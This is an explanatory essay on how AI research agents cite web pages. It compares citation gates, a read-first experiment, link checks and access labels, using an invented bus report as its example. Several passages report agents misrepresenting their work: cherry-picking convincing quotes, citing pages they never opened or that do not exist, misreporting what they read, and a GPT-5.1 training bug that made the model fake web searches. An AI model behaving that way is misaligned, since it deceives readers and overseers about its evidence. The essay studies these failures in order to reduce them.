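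A stricter rule lets the agent cite only pages it has opened. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent under this rule. Its search results have IDs that start with S, and pages it has opened successfully have IDs that start with W. The prompt forbids citing S IDs or failed visits. Training supports the rule only weakly, since 6% of the reward for a finished report depends on whether the citation IDs match evidence from the run. The agent could therefore still break the rule. Even when it opens a page, it sees only an extract of up to 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words), which another model selects to fit the agent's goal.

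The strictest approach requires the agent to save a passage from a page before citing it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI model that worked this way, answering questions using a text-only browser. To use a page as a reference, the model had to issue a "Quote" command containing the words it wanted. The software saved those words, with the page's title and site, only if it found them on the current page, so the model couldn't invent a quotation. Once browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved passages, and wrote its answer from them.

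*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar rule. A model chooses pages from their titles and snippets, the software opens them, and a model extracts evidence from the text. The system keeps a page as evidence only if the model judges that evidence useful.

In 56% of comparisons, human raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of people using the same browser. WebGPT had no version without the Quote command, so this doesn't show that quoting improved the answers. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encouraged the model to pick passages that raters would find convincing, even if these gave an unfair picture of the evidence. In the invented migraine trial, for example, a model could quote the average benefit and leave out the paragraph on aura.

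### Three gates applied to the bus report

The invented report on free buses had ten citations to eight pages. Its log records no saved passages, so suppose the agent saved a passage from a/fares for citation 1 and another from h/survey for citation 8.

| Citations | Page | Passes if a tool returned it? | Passes if the agent opened it? | Passes if the agent saved a passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
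| 1 | a/fares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | a/fares | Yes | Yes | Yes, although the passage is for another claim |
| 2, 7 | b/buses | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | c/study | Yes | No, the request failed | No |
| 5 | f/pdf/101 | Yes | Yes, although the agent opened only the abstract | No |
| 6 | d/news | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | h/survey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | e/data | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | m/tables | No | No | No |
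| **Citations that survive** | | **9 of 10** | **4 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

The loosest gate removes only m/tables, which may be an invented address. The gate for opened pages removes five more citations. If it required exact address matches, it would also remove citations 3 and 5, whose addresses differ slightly from the ones the agent opened. A gate that required a saved passage for each claim, rather than for each page, would also remove citation 3.

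The losses look severe because the table shows a first draft. If the software sent the refused citations back, the agent could open b/buses, d/news and e/data. If all three pages loaded and supported their claims, eight of the ten citations would pass the gate for opened pages. Opening the three pages would add about 7,500 tokens, by Anthropic's estimate for an average web page, and those tokens would be processed again at later steps.

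That leaves c/study, which would not load, and m/tables. For each, the agent could look for another source, drop the claim or tell the reader it could not check the claim. If the software just deleted the links, the report would keep two claims without sources, and the reader would not know that anything had gone wrong.

### An experiment with compulsory reading

In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested a related rule, called "read-first". They gave 540 questions to an agent running on Luna. Each question described a research paper that the agent had to identify. After each search, the agent had to look inside a paper before it could search again or answer. If it tried to skip this step, the software searched the text of the highest-ranked unread paper instead.

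| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Searches inside papers, per question | 7.56 | 9.63 |
| Tokens per question | 807,000 | 846,000 |
| Runs stopped by the limit on turns | 36 | 66 |
| Questions where the agent looked inside the right paper | 191 | 199 |
| Correct answers | 133 (24.6%) | 133 (24.6%) |

The agent searched inside papers 27% more often and used 5% more tokens, but it got no more answers right. Sixty answers changed from wrong to right, and another sixty changed from right to wrong.

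The rule mostly forced the agent to read the wrong papers. Only 22 of the 1,720 forced searches (1.3%) were in the right paper, compared with 381 of the 3,478 searches the agent chose to make (11%). More reading could still have helped. Without the rule, the right paper appeared in the search results for 476 questions, and the agent answered 277 of them wrongly without ever looking inside it.

A citation gate should waste less effort, because it would make the agent read the pages it has already chosen to cite. Li and Zhao's experiment can't confirm this, because they scored only whether the agent named the right paper and so could not detect an improvement in what a report says about its sources. They also ran each condition only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is −4.1 to +4.1 percentage points.

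### Checking links after the draft

Software can also check a report's citations after the agent has written it. The simplest check is whether each link works. Rao and colleagues found that, across ten models and agents, 5–18% of links did not work, and they classed 3–13% of all links as invented. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates, with 18.5% broken and 13.3% invented. OpenAI's had 10.1% broken and 3.5% invented.

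No later study appears to have directly tested Rao and colleagues' suggestion that OpenAI's agent might cite only pages it has visited. The audit by Singha Roy and colleagues covered OpenAI models with a web search tool, not the Deep Research product. The 3.5% figure gives some reason to doubt the suggestion. If the agent cited only pages it had opened, the links behind that figure must have led to real pages that later disappeared and that the Wayback Machine had never saved. This is possible because the archive is incomplete, so the figure doesn't settle the question.

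Rao and colleagues also built a tool called urlhealth, which lets models run the study's Wayback Machine test on their own links. Three models used it while answering 435 questions.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links in the final answers | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

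This is a large improvement for a tool of 83 lines of code, but the model has to act on the results. In an early trial with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still broken because the model kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. For another 10–20% of links, the tool could not determine whether the page existed, often because of paywalls or blocks on bots. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to working pages or to sites that blocked access.

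A working link doesn't show that the agent read the page. *CiteAudit* (2026), whose full title includes the question "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", doesn't test whether the agent read its source either. Its judge, a language model, compares a reference's title and authors with search results. The reference passes if a matching publication exists, even if the agent that cited it had seen only the title.

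### Checking what the pages contain

A more thorough check opens every cited page and compares it with the claim it is cited for. Some systems do part of this. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which answers questions about companies' finances, uses code to reject a draft if it lacks citations or contains a number missing from the system's notes. The code does not check whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

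Comparing every claim with the full text of its source takes a lot of computation, because the documents cited in one report can exceed 300,000 tokens. The checker could instead search each page for the relevant passage, which would take less computation but could miss a qualification elsewhere on the page.

Checking at the end can also miss important context, however much money is spent on it, because the checker starts from a finished sentence and looks for support. It would approve "patients on drug A had on average 2.0 fewer headache days" without noticing that most patients had no clear benefit. An agent that had read the page before writing might have written a different sentence. To catch such omissions, the checker also has to look for evidence that limits the claim, as Singha Roy and colleagues did for SmoothScore.

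### Pages the agent can't open

A gate that accepts only pages the agent has opened would exclude many good sources. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent that obeys robots.txt and stays out of pages behind paywalls or logins. Under such a gate, that agent could cite at most the public abstract of a subscription article. The gate could also push citations towards worse sources, because reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

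An access label would let the agent keep such a source and tell the reader how little of it the agent saw. In the bus report, the label for b/buses would be "search result only", for f/pdf/101 "abstract only" and for c/study "page could not be opened". Some research systems already record similar information. SearchSwarm's "(search snippet)" mark appears in the report itself. *Dr.Credit* uses S and W IDs to separate search results from opened pages, though these are meant to guide the agent. *FinVeriQA* uses IDs starting with H for headlines and F for sections of company filings, so anyone who sees the IDs can tell which kind of evidence the system used.

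Labels that mark pages the agent saw only in search results are very easy to produce and would correct the impression that the agent read them in full. The labels don't make the cited claims more accurate, and readers may ignore them or trust the report less.

The software should use the tool log to label whether each cited page was opened, because a model may misreport what it read. It would also need to detect failed fetches, or it would label a login form as an opened page. A good label would also give the amount of text returned, since "opened" is too vague when the tool returned only the first 900 words. Only Anthropic could accurately label the amount of text in Claude's encrypted search results.

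The rule could also be stricter for some claims than for others. A snippet may be enough for the date of an event, if the agent labels it as a snippet. For a claim about whether a drug works, an agent that can't open the study should look for another source or say that it hasn't read the study.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

Any rule that counts how often agents open pages encourages them to open pages just to satisfy it. In Li and Zhao's experiment, even an unsuccessful search inside a paper counted. An agent required to open pages before citing them could likewise open one, ignore the text and keep the sentence it had already planned.

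Rewarding agents for opening pages could teach them to open pages without reading them. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes an explanation attributed to OpenAI of how a similar problem arose in GPT-5.1. A training bug rewarded "superficial web-tool use", and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This is apparently the calculator behaviour that OpenAI classes as deceptive.

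*Dr.Credit* trains agents by rewarding them for the evidence a page adds. Each training question comes with a list of things a good report should contain. After the agent opens a page, a second model compares the text with the evidence the agent already has for each item. Opening the page earns no credit if it adds nothing, 0.2 if it adds partial support and 0.5 if it adds valuable new evidence. A search also earns credit if it led to a useful page.

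An agent trained this way opened fewer pages and wrote better reports than a version trained only on the quality of its final reports. On 128 test questions, Zhu and colleagues scored 365 page visits by the first agent and 668 by the second. In the main evaluation on those questions, the first agent's reports received 70.6 out of 100 and the second's 67.4. The number of pages opened is therefore a poor target in itself. The comparison doesn't test the rule against citing search results, because both versions had the same prompt.

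Benchmarks could also give developers a reason to improve how agents read, but most score only the answer. Of the eleven earlier benchmarks listed in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), only two examine the research process. The paper's own benchmark, DeepHalluBench, scores the whole run on 100 questions chosen because agents tend to get them wrong.

One of its scores penalises an agent for overlooking important evidence. The software groups the retrieved passages by meaning and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. For each group *c* that the agent ignored, the penalty is

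*P<sub>c</sub>* = *S<sub>c</sub>* × *N<sub>c</sub>* / *R<sub>c</sub>*

where *S<sub>c</sub>* is the size of the group, *R<sub>c</sub>* is its rank, and *N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. If an agent ignored a group of six passages ranked second but used three less relevant groups, the penalty would be 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. The benchmark adds up the penalties and divides the total by the worst possible score. Grok's agent scored 0.48 and OpenAI's 0.31, where lower is better.

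Another score measures misattribution, where the cited documents don't support a claim but others the agent retrieved may. The rate was 7.5% of claims for OpenAI's agent and 11% for Gemini's. This score could detect some agents that write from one source and cite another.

None of the benchmark's six scores measures whether the agent opened the pages it cited. A benchmark could easily add the share of cited pages the agent opened, where the log records this, but an agent could raise that score by citing fewer pages or by opening pages it never uses. QUEST's results also suggest that opening pages doesn't guarantee careful conclusions. A benchmark would therefore need to pair this share with a measure of whether the agent's report represents the cited pages fairly.
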